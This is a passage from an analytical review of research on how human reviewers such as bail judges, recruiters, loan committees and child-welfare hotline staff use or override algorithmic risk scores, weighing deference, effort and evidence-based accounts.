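Several things could explain why these assessors responded differently from the judges in Kentucky. The assessors rated applicants on a scale, where a good score can raise a mark slightly, while a judge either keeps the lenient default or rejects it. The assessors also had less to fear from a mistake than judges, who may face public anger if they release someone dangerous. Finally, a score may correct a bias that comes from lack of information more easily than one that comes from fear or dislike. Neither study tested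 these explanations.

The experiment also fits the deference view, because assessors who stopped reading the applications and copied the scores would have closed the gap just as completely if the scores were fair. They would also have reproduced any bias in the tool. Avery and colleagues calculate that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less gender diversity than recruiting without AI.

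### Telling prejudice from evidence

Reviewers can have good reasons to override more scores in one group than in another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants. A judge who is lenient with all young defendants will therefore set aside more high scores for Black defendants without considering race. An unprejudiced judge could also make more overrides toward harsher treatment in a group whose files more often contain serious facts that the tool ignores.

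An override rests on legitimate evidence if it depends on a fact about the individual that matters to the decision and that the reviewer would treat the same way in a member of another group. If the fact is meant to improve the forecast, the score must not already fully reflect it. A recruiter who rejects Mehmet over a gap in his CV but overlooks the same gap in Michael's fails this test, even though the gap is real. Asking reviewers for their reasons is therefore not enough, because they can cite a true fact that they would have ignored in someone else.

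Court records are a weak basis for this test. Researchers can compare defendants with the same risk score and recorded history, but the judge may have seen a threatening message or heard from a victim, and the records may not show it. The harsher treatment of Black defendants in Virginia therefore points to prejudice, but differences in such unrecorded evidence could also explain it. Controlling for more of the recorded facts would not rule this out.

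Records can also mislead when judges differ in how often they override recommendations. Suppose one judge overrides 40 per cent of lenient recommendations and another 10 per cent, and neither considers race. If the first judge hears 80 per cent of the Black defendants' cases and 20 per cent of the white defendants', the override rate will be 34 per cent for Black defendants and 16 per cent for white ones. Comparing defendants within each judge's cases removes this difference.

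Reoffending after release offers another clue. If judges required stronger evidence of safety before releasing Black defendants, the Black defendants they released might commit fewer offences than released white defendants with the same score. But, as in Wisconsin, the comparison leaves out the people who stayed in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Average reoffending among those released can also differ between groups even when judges apply the same standard to both, because some groups include more people whose risk is far from the cutoff for release.

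Experimenters avoid most of these difficulties by changing only the detail that indicates a person's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background, and Avery and colleagues hid the applicants' names. If the file and the score stay the same, better evidence cannot explain a different decision. The decision might still come from a belief that men and women with identical CVs perform differently on average. Even if that belief were statistically accurate, the reviewer would be judging the person by the group.

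To find out whether people also use the score selectively, researchers would have to vary both the applicant's group and the score in the same experiment, and ask some participants to decide without a score. They could then see whether a low score lowers a Turkish applicant's chances more than a German applicant's. Adding a strong or weak reference to the file would help show how closely people had read it. A recruiter who rejects Mehmet however strong his reference is, but rejects Michael only when the reference is weak, is using the reference only to judge Michael.

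## The view that people read as closely as it pays them to

A recruiter who checks only the scores that surprise her may be acting on a prejudice. She may also be saving effort, because a surprising score is more likely to be wrong. On the effort account, a reviewer reads the file when she expects to gain more from it than it costs her:

chance the score is wrong × chance of spotting the error × value of correcting it > cost of reading

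All four quantities are the reviewer's own estimates. The value is what a correction is worth to her, which may be far less than what it is worth to the applicant.

Suppose that a decision-maker values correcting an error at 100 and the effort of reading a file at 5, and that she spots half of the errors in the files she reads. If the score is wrong 12 per cent of the time, the expected gain from reading a file is 0.12 × 0.5 × 100 = 6. This is more than 5, so she reads every file, corrects half of the errors, and gets 94 per cent of her decisions right. Her employer then buys a tool that is wrong only 9 per cent of the time. The expected gain falls to 4.5, so she stops reading and gets 91 per cent right, three points fewer than before, even though the new tool is three points more accurate than the old one.

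In this example, she stops reading once the tool's error rate falls below 10 per cent. Without her checks, the tool would have to be wrong less than 6 per cent of the time to beat the 94 per cent accuracy she achieved by checking the worse tool.

The example assumes that she never overrides a correct score. If she overrode more than about 7 per cent of the worse tool's correct scores, reading would reduce the number of correct decisions she made.

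She has good reason to stop reading. If a right decision is worth 100 and the effort of reading is counted as 5, she averages 94 − 5 = 89 per case with the worse tool and 91 with the better one. The applicants are worse off because they bear the additional mistakes and gain nothing from the effort she saves.

An employer could keep the reviewer reading by making corrections worth more to her, but the reward needed rises as the tool improves. A correction has to be worth at least 83 to her when the score is wrong 12 per cent of the time, 111 at 9 per cent and 500 at 2 per cent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that also implies that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. The paper adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If our reviewer spotted only a quarter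 of the errors at 2 per cent, a correction would have to be worth at least 1,000 to her.

### When the reviewer can tell which scores are doubtful

The example treats every score as equally likely to be wrong. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, has a fuller model, in which some scores are more doubtful than others and the reviewer can tell which. A machine gives each candidate a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and suitable candidates tend to get higher signals. If half of the candidates are suitable, then

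odds that the candidate is suitable = (*s* / (1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹

Here *a* is the machine's precision. When *a* is 1, the odds are even whatever the signal, so the machine is useless. As *a* grows, the signals become more conclusive. The reviewer can follow the signal or read the file, which reveals the truth for certain at a cost *C*. A right decision is worth 1. She reads the file only if the chance that the candidate is suitable lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

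With a reading cost of 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Precision *a* | Machine alone is right | Files the reviewer reads | Reviewer and machine are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

Dell'Acqua proves that accuracy falls and then recovers as the machine improves. The fall is tiny in this case because the reviewer still reads the doubtful files and skips only those where the machine is probably right. A large drop requires a case more like the first example, where she can't tell which scores to doubt and stops reading the files altogether.

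The model also assumes that people who read a case never misjudge it, so it implies that distrusting the machine never makes decisions worse, because distrust only makes people read more. A real reviewer who distrusts an accurate score may replace it with a less accurate guess.

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform for an hour each. They charged their usual rates, which averaged about $40, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter looked at 44 CVs for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to interview each candidate based only on whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Dell'Acqua had built the CVs from an OECD survey that measured adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

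Recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds. A weaker AI gave the right recommendation for about 75 per cent of candidates and a stronger one for about 85 per cent. Both used algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. A third, near-perfect AI revealed the right answer. Recruiters read in the instructions how accurate their AI was.

The first 12 CVs were practice, with feedback after each decision, and the AI appeared from the fifth CV onwards. The main results come from the other 32, without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Adding Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI gives these figures:

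| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the stronger one, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The effort account predicts this for people who know that their tool makes more mistakes.

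The comparison with the group without AI fits this view less well. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent almost as long on each CV as those with none, although the paper's title suggests that a good AI sends people to sleep. The weaker AI increased the time by half. If recruiters read in proportion to what they could gain, those with no AI to fall back on should have taken the longest. Perhaps recruiters with the weaker AI spent the extra time weighing a recommendation they didn't trust against their own opinion. They opened sections of the CV about as often as everyone else, so they may have thought for longer without looking at more of the file.

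The effect on accuracy is also doubtful. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the stronger AI, but chance could easily produce that difference (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that took account of how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

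### Whether the AI would have done better alone

The stronger AI alone was right about 85 per cent of the time, roughly ten points more often than the recruiters who used it. The weaker AI was right about 75 per cent of the time, the same as its users. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

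The recruiters with the stronger AI overrode it in about 26 per cent of cases, and their accuracy implies that roughly seven in ten of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They would have done better by following the AI every time, so following it too much does not explain their poor results.

Recruiters with the weaker AI agreed with it only 53 per cent of the time but were right in 75 per cent of cases. By the same calculation, they would have had to catch about 95 per cent of its mistakes while overriding nearly a third of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72 per cent of the time unaided. Dell'Acqua may have counted agreement in a way the paper does not explain, so the 53 per cent figure is weak evidence of how independently these recruiters judged.

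He attributes the benefit of the weaker AI to experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to think for themselves. Among participants who said they had considerable experience in recruitment or human resources, the weaker AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and the stronger one by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the rest, which fits the idea that experienced recruiters were more willing to override it.

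But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis counted as less experienced, about a dozen in each of the four groups, and chance could account for the difference between their results and the others'. With the weaker AI, experienced recruiters spent an extra 10.9 seconds per CV, only slightly more than the extra 9.2 seconds the others spent.

Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI. Their lead over the group without AI was 3.3 points on the first 16 CVs and 3.1 on the last 16, so any learning must have happened during the practice.

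Collins also points out that the instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters were told that the stronger AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some". They may have reacted to this wording more than to the accuracy. Collins doubts that the result on accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the result on time.

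The study is still a working paper. The HBS AI Institute cites it as one, dated 2022, in its 2026 retrospective *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, and stresses that Dell'Acqua does not advise organisations to install worse AI.

The task was also narrow. The recruiters had to guess one measurable skill for a client they didn't know, and the job advertisement had warned them that there was little information about each candidate. They had no interview or reference that could reveal a decisive fact, so in the effort account's terms, their chance of spotting an error was low however long they read. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people spend more time when they expect more errors, but poor evidence of how much that time helps when the file contains more information.

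### Paying attention where the AI is unsure

A larger experiment on fact-checking tested the same idea with different levels of confidence from a single AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They could look things up and earned 35 cents for every right answer, as well as a chance to win $20.

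Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50 per cent likely to be true. They seem to have saved their effort for the cases where the AI helped least, as the effort account predicts. Some of the difference may instead have arisen because the statements with more certain ratings also seem to have been slightly easier for people to judge.

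A second stage with 2,000 new participants avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random which statements to show with the AI's estimate. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds on a statement with the estimate and 48.3 seconds without it. They reported using outside sources for 63 per cent of statements with it and 69 per cent without it. Seeing the estimate therefore reduced their effort, but by much less than the gap of nearly 40 per cent between Dell'Acqua's two groups.

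Participants were still more accurate with the AI's estimates, at about 73 per cent compared with 69 per cent without them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that participants' reduced effort did too little harm to justify hiding the estimates. Participants would have been even more accurate if they had followed the AI when it was confident, but they trusted their own judgment too much. People can evidently read less because of a score and still override it too often.

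An employer might try to encourage more effort by increasing the reward for correcting errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers offered raters a bonus for accuracy. The bonus did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, or reduce their over-reliance on the AI, though it seemed to help on harder examples. The effort account could still be right, since a larger reward makes no difference if people can't recognise the errors however hard they look.

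That flexibility is also a weakness. Researchers rarely observe how much a reviewer gains from a correction or how much effort reading takes her, so they can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by assuming the right values. The students in Skitka's flight simulator skipped a check that took only a glance, although their aid sometimes failed. Perhaps they thought little was at stake, or perhaps they never weighed the benefit against the effort and fell into the habit of waiting for the aid. Researchers can test the account in a way that could refute it only if they change one quantity and hold the others steady.

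### Loan committees that expected a score

At BancaMia, a Colombian bank, scores led people to work harder. The bank makes loans averaging less than $1,300 to small businesses, most of which have no audited accounts. A loan officer visits the applicant and collects whatever information she can. For example, she might count the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime to estimate its sales. The application then goes to a committee of the loan officer, her branch manager and one or two credit specialists.

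The committee can approve the loan, often for a different amount, or reject it. It can also put off the decision by referring the application to a regional manager or sending the officer back for more information. Both kinds of delay are expensive for the bank, since a regional manager's basic wage is four to eight times a loan officer's. But the members' bonuses depend on the number, size and repayment of the loans the branch issues, whoever decides on them. A committee that refers a hard case to a regional manager therefore saves itself work and can still earn the bonus.

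In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested a new credit score in eight of the bank's branches over four months. The score was a statistical model's estimate of default risk, based on information in the application, including the officer's own ratings of such matters as how well organised the business seemed. It therefore gave the committee no new facts about the borrower, although it could still help by summarising the facts they had.

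When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant used a random number generator to assign it to one of three procedures:

- For 335 applications, the committee decided without a score.
- For 563, it saw the score at the start.
- For 523, it made a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would appear straight afterwards and that it could then change its mind.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89 per cent of applications. Having a score, under either procedure, raised that rate by 4.6 percentage points (standard error 1.8), which reduced the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths. Referrals to the regional manager fell by almost half.

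Committees with scores also spent 0.76 minutes longer on each application, an increase of 16 per cent on an average of 4.7 minutes. If the score had replaced their analysis, they should have finished sooner. The extra time went mostly to applications that took longer than average, which suggests that committees were working on hard cases they would otherwise have passed on.

The provisional decisions help explain why. Before seeing any score, committees that expected one reached a decision 3.9 percentage points more often than committees that did not. After they saw the score, the difference rose to 5.2 points. About three-quarters of the improvement came before the score appeared, but that share is only a rough estimate because the standard errors are nearly two points. Committees almost never reversed a provisional decision.

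### Why expecting a score could change behaviour

The score can't have informed a decision that the committee made before seeing it. Both sets of committees had the same kind of file, so expecting to see the score seems to have changed how they used the file. Pay does not explain this, because the bank did not link bonuses to the score.

Monitoring could explain it, because everyone at the table, including the branch manager, would soon see the score beside the committee's provisional view. In *The Incentive Effect of IT*, an earlier version of the study, Paravisini and Schoar (2013) suggest that members damage their reputations if they refer an application to the boss and the score shows that it was easy to decide. A loan officer might also hesitate to exaggerate the merits of a friend's business if a poor score were about to appear.

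A score may also make committee members more willing to decide difficult cases, because they can point to it in their defence if a loan goes bad. That willingness alone would produce more decisions without any closer examination. The longer discussions are some evidence against this explanation, but Paravisini and Schoar could not separate discussion time before the score appeared from discussion time after it, and they say they cannot identify the exact mechanism.

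The design allows another explanation. Committees that expected a score also had to make a provisional decision, which the other committees did not. A decision is easier to make when it can be revised a minute later, and people may be reluctant to reverse it once they have made it. The researchers would have needed a group that made provisional decisions with no score to follow to separate this from the effect of expecting a score.

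Results from later in the trial also complicate the monitoring explanation. Committees began to reach more decisions on applications without scores too, and by the third month the difference between the procedures was no longer distinguishable from zero. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to work out the score from the file. Monitoring might have got members to examine hard cases at first, but it can't directly explain why they did so when there would be no score to check them against.

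Committees made more decisions with scores, but in the randomised trial the scores had no clear effect on defaults. During the trial, the pilot branches had a default rate 1.2 percentage points lower than similar branches elsewhere, but the difference was only weakly significant. There is no sign that committees reached more decisions by being careless. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists *The Incentive Effect of Scores* as a working paper, so it should be read with the same caution as Dell'Acqua's.

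### When a score replaces reading and when it prompts it

How closely people read depends partly on when they see the recommendation. A recruiter who sees it as soon as she opens an application has an answer before she has read anything. If she sees it only after committing to her own judgment, it can't save her the work of forming one, which is why some designers show it only then.

But timing alone cannot explain the Colombian results. Committees that saw the score at the start also reached more decisions than those without one, and spent longer on them. The difference between the two procedures with scores was not statistically significant. In both, colleagues and a superior could compare the committee's conclusion with the score. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a bonus for accuracy but worked alone, with no superior watching how they reached each decision.

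The possibility of a check adds a term to the reviewer's calculation:

gain from correcting errors + (chance that someone notices an unread file × cost to the reviewer) > cost of reading

In the earlier example, the reviewer stopped reading when the score was wrong 9 per cent of the time, because her expected gain from reading was 4.5 and the cost was 5. Suppose there is now a 5 per cent chance that her manager will notice an unread file, and that she would lose 20 if caught. This raises her expected gain from reading by 1, to 5.5, so she reads again and gets 95.5 per cent of her decisions right. Researchers try to change the same gain in accountability experiments, in which people expect to justify their judgments.

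A manager can also use the score in a way that discourages reading. Suppose he penalises the reviewer 20 for every override, even when she is right. Correcting an error is then worth only 80 to her. Even with the tool that is wrong 12 per cent of the time, her expected gain from reading falls from 6 to 4.8, and she stops. Paravisini and Schoar considered whether committee members would cater to the score in this way and ignore what they knew about the borrower. They found no evidence of it at BancaMia, where members' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, not on whether the committee had agreed with the score.

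Other differences between the recruiters and the loan committees could also matter. The recruiters had to say yes or no to every candidate, so they could not pass hard cases to someone else. The committees worked in groups, and one member had met the borrower. To separate the effects of timing and monitoring, researchers would have to give the same reviewers the same files and independently vary when the score appears and whether a supervisor will see it beside the decision.

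## Whether overrides draw on real evidence about the person

Having a reviewer read a person's file helps that person only if the reviewer finds something in it that the score missed. An override may rest on such a fact, on prejudice or on something irrelevant, and counting overrides can't show which. Prejudice may explain some overrides in Kentucky, where Albright found a racial gap in bail among defendants with identical risk scores. The independence view implies that most overrides rest on facts, while the selective view implies that many rest on prejudice.

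### Outcomes that nobody sees

The obvious test is to check what happened after each override. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 700 of 1,000 defendants. Both would release the same 600 and detain the same 200. The judge releases 100 people whom the algorithm would detain, and detains 100 whom it would release. Of the 100 she releases by overriding the algorithm, 20 miss court or commit a crime.

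Whether her overrides helped depends on how many of the 100 people she jailed would have misbehaved if released. If 30 would have, her overrides prevented 10 cases of misconduct overall, but if only 10 would have, they added 10. Nobody can find out, because those people were in jail. This is the selective labels problem again, in which the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. A bank, likewise, never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

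Comparing the jailed defendants with released ones who have the same score does not solve the problem, because the jailed defendants may have been more dangerous than their scores indicated. The judge may have jailed them because of something she saw that is not in the records, and this is what the researcher wants to test.

When cases are assigned to judges at random, a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants on average. The lenient judge releases some of the kinds of people whom the strict judge jails, so researchers can observe what those people do. The Wisconsin bail trial randomised the risk printout instead and involved only one judge, so it couldn't show whether some judges override better than others.

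### Judges compared with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this approach in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reached bail judges more or less at random. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain and often overrode it. The law allowed them to consider only facts relevant to the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. This makes the test fairer than it would be in sentencing, where the Virginia judges could accept a forecast and still be lenient with young defendants.

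The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm when both release the same share of defendants, so they differ only in whom they release. Otherwise, a judge who jailed more people would have less misconduct among those she released even if she was no better at predicting it.

They then have to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm's choices would have produced. In an invented example, one judge releases 80 per cent of defendants with a risk score of 6 or lower, and 10 per cent of those she releases misbehave. Another judge releases 90 per cent of such defendants, and 11 per cent of those released misbehave. If the trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would have a misconduct rate of 12 per cent, and so would the algorithm if it released everyone with a score of 6 or lower.

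Suppose this cutoff would release 70 per cent of defendants. A judge who also releases 70 per cent, but whose released defendants have a misconduct rate of 14 per cent, has chosen worse than the algorithm would have. Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation at many cutoffs because judges' release rates differ.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random ones. In the abstract of their *Review of Economic Studies* article, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 per cent figures and add that the better judges also outperformed the algorithm on fairness.

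The results were similar with other ways of extending the trend and other definitions of misconduct. But the method still needs an estimate for people whom even lenient judges jailed. It also measures each judge's overrides as a whole, so a judge in the worse group may have spotted several real dangers but made a larger number of bad guesses.

### What the better judges noticed

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. They also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked alike on the recorded facts, and they had similar years of experience. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

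Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were using private information by building a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual response to age or past convictions but omits whatever else affected her in a particular case. The better judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so what it omitted must have been useful. The worse judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests that their departures from their usual responses were mostly noise.

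The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which were much stronger predictors. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, with no detectable change in the misconduct rate among those they released.

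In a survey, the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Judges may not describe their reasoning accurately, but the answers fit the court records. They also suggest that prejudice and noise can occur together, since a judge who relies on race has less reason to look for facts about the individual.

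The better judges may have changed some defendants' behaviour as well as predicting it well. They more often required treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems, while the worse judges more often required money. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, part of the better judges' advantage came from that help rather than from forecasting risk more accurately. That would still be a good use of what they knew about the person.

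Hiring managers seem to resemble the typical judge more than the best ones. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied how long employees stayed when the managers who hired them could override a job test's recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. If those managers had mostly been spotting talent that the test missed, their hires should have been better.

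The comparison is valid only if managers choose from similar applicants, because a manager with weak applicants might have to override more often and would also make worse hires. Length of service is only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might knowingly choose someone who will work well for a year and then leave.

### When the hotline displayed the wrong score

A fault in Allegheny County's child welfare software created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves. Hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a reported family (send someone to investigate). Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. A high enough placement score triggers a "mandatory" screen-in, which staff can reverse only with a supervisor's approval.

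For a time, the software wrongly read some family records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far off. If staff had followed the score alone, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not that score was correct.

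Staff did not rely only on the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Families whose correct score made them mandatory cases had about the same chance of an investigation even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff screened in 66 per cent of the families labelled by the software as mandatory screen-ins, but only 57 per cent of those labelled that way by mistake. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken cases, so the rate for correctly labelled families was higher. Outside the top range of scores, however, staff did not clearly tend to discount scores that were too high. They seem to have been better at noticing danger when a score was too low than at clearing a family whose score was too high.

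This is good evidence that something besides the displayed score affected the decisions. Staff had heard the caller's account and could still look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, so they had practice reading those records.

But staff who ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. They do seem to have paid it some attention, because after the tool arrived, the share of high-risk families they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. A worker could still have decided from the call alone, without checking the score against the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no log of what staff opened, so their study shows that decisions reflected information beyond the displayed score, but not that anyone caught the error by checking the records.

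The study also defines a wrong score as one that differs from the tool's own correct calculation, so a score it treats as correct can still be a bad forecast for a particular child. The researchers also checked whether investigators opened a case after visiting the family. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 per cent of the others. This supports the hotline staff's judgment, but selective labels limit this evidence, because investigators did not visit the families whom staff had screened out.

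### A narrower racial gap than the algorithm's

Staff at the same hotline also made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. In their original 2022 paper, Cheng and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

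The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated the calculations:

| Corrected data | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

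The main finding held, but the first row shows that the gap had been about as small before the tool existed. Staff kept the tool from widening the gap, which is useful, but they did not narrow the gap families had already experienced.

Lee and colleagues credit the staff's holistic judgment with narrowing the racial gap, but the screen-in rates alone can't confirm this, because careless overrides would also narrow it. Suppose staff had followed the tool in 40 per cent of cases and decided the rest by lottery, screening in 38.4 per cent of those children regardless of race. They would have screened in 50.2 per cent of Black children and 43.0 per cent of white children overall, almost exactly the real figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results make it unlikely that staff decided at random. Still, a smaller gap is evidence about fairness, and researchers need another measure to tell whether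 staff read the files well.

Comparing accuracy might have helped show whether overrides drew on real evidence, but the result reversed when the data were corrected. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis can show which was more accurate. They add that staff weren't trying to predict the outcome the tool was built to predict.

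### A trial that followed every child

A later experiment avoided much of the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran the trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county over 17 months. They randomized by household whether the team discussing the report could see a score for the child's risk of entering foster care.

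The score summarised the family's history, most of which the team could look up anyway. It did not use the new allegation, so the caller's account was private information in the sense used here.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The teams investigated about the same share of children as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm without simply following the score.

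The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, the teams wrote more about family structure and recent changes in the home. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through the family's history and let them concentrate on the current allegation. The notes may exaggerate the change, since a team with a score that summarizes the history has less need to write the history down.

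The trial is strong evidence that people can use a score well without deferring to it, although the result for the index was only just statistically significant. The trial doesn't isolate the value of overrides, because it randomized access to the score, not whether teams followed it. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool would outperform the tool alone. But no families had decisions made by the tool alone, which would have been illegal, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how those decisions would have turned out.

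### What college advisers knew about their students

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for private information in the work of five advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers had software that flagged students at risk of doing badly. They met the students regularly and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a course schedule or recommending another appointment.

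Schechtman and colleagues paired students whose data at enrolment were nearly identical, then randomly swapped the help the two had received, repeating this many times. If advisers had used only the recorded data, the swaps should not have weakened the link between the help and the students' later results. For five kinds of help, the actual assignments predicted grades or continued enrolment better than the swapped ones did. These five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the researchers estimate that two-thirds were plausibly "expertly targeted".

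That figure is best read as an upper estimate for the kinds of help the test detected, because it counts every use of them, including routine ones. For example, advisers recommended a schedule to most students, and a student who asks for next term's schedule probably already intends to come back. Three of the five kinds predicted worse results, perhaps because advisers gave them to students in trouble, although the test alone can't rule out that the help did harm.

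The test also accounted for only some of the information an algorithm could use. The researchers had no record of the actual risk scores and did not include the students' changing college grades. An adviser who warned a student because of last term's poor marks could pass the test, even though an algorithm could easily have used those marks too.

The advisers' notes are more convincing evidence that decisions drew on facts about the individual student. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Advisers also gave different answers to two similar requests about maths because the students' circumstances differed. One student was uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer, and the adviser agreed to a withdrawal because the student had already completed two summer classes. The other wanted a "break" from maths but needed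 more credits, so the adviser urged them to take the course.

None of these decisions was an override in the strict sense, because a warning that a student is at risk doesn't include a recommended action. The study shows that advisers learned things that the records lacked and acted on them. It gives much weaker evidence that doing so improved the students' results.

### When an override is likely to help

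An override has to clear a higher bar than many reviewers may realise. Suppose a yes-or-no recommendation is right 85 per cent of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An override helps only if the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right once the reviewer has taken the new fact into account. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the recommendation is wrong = (0.15 / 0.85) × (how common the fact is when it is wrong / how common the fact is when it is right)

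If an algorithm is right 85 per cent of the time, a fact about the person justifies overriding it only if that fact is at least 5.7 times as common among the algorithm's mistakes as among its correct recommendations. A broken leg easily passes this test, but an out-of-state address almost certainly doesn't. If the algorithm is right only 70 per cent of the time, a ratio of 2.3 is enough, so the same fact can justify overriding a poor algorithm but not a good one.

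This helps explain why the hotline staff in Allegheny County did well while most of the bail judges did not. The staff had the correct records and a fresh account of the incident, and some of the scores they saw were badly wrong. The judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but many gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

Feedback should help reviewers learn which facts matter, though none of these studies tested this directly. Judges learn little from ordinary experience because they see only the mistakes they make by releasing people. After hearing about someone else's case, the worse judges became harsher but no more accurate. A useful report would give each judge the results of all her overrides, including an estimate of how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

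Such reports would also show who should have more discretion, much as Meehl wanted when he proposed checking clinicians' records. With a misconduct rate of about 16 per cent, a court would need more than 900 released defendants per judge to detect a difference of 2.4 percentage points with reasonable confidence. Many recruiters and caseworkers will never handle that many cases, so employers may have to evaluate groups of reviewers, or particular reasons for overriding, instead of individual reviewers.

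Schechtman and colleagues propose assigning advisers to students at random, which would help separate the effect of an adviser's judgment from that of the tool. A study of how staff use case files would also have to vary what the files contain. Researchers could give hotline staff closed reports with the score visible, assign the reports at random, and remove the caller's account from half of them. They could log what staff opened and use hospital records to see which children later came to harm, comparing only children whose families had received the same response at the time. If overrides identified the harmed children better when staff had the caller's account, staff must have been drawing on it; otherwise, the overrides had some other basis.

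## Warnings, accountability, workload and experience

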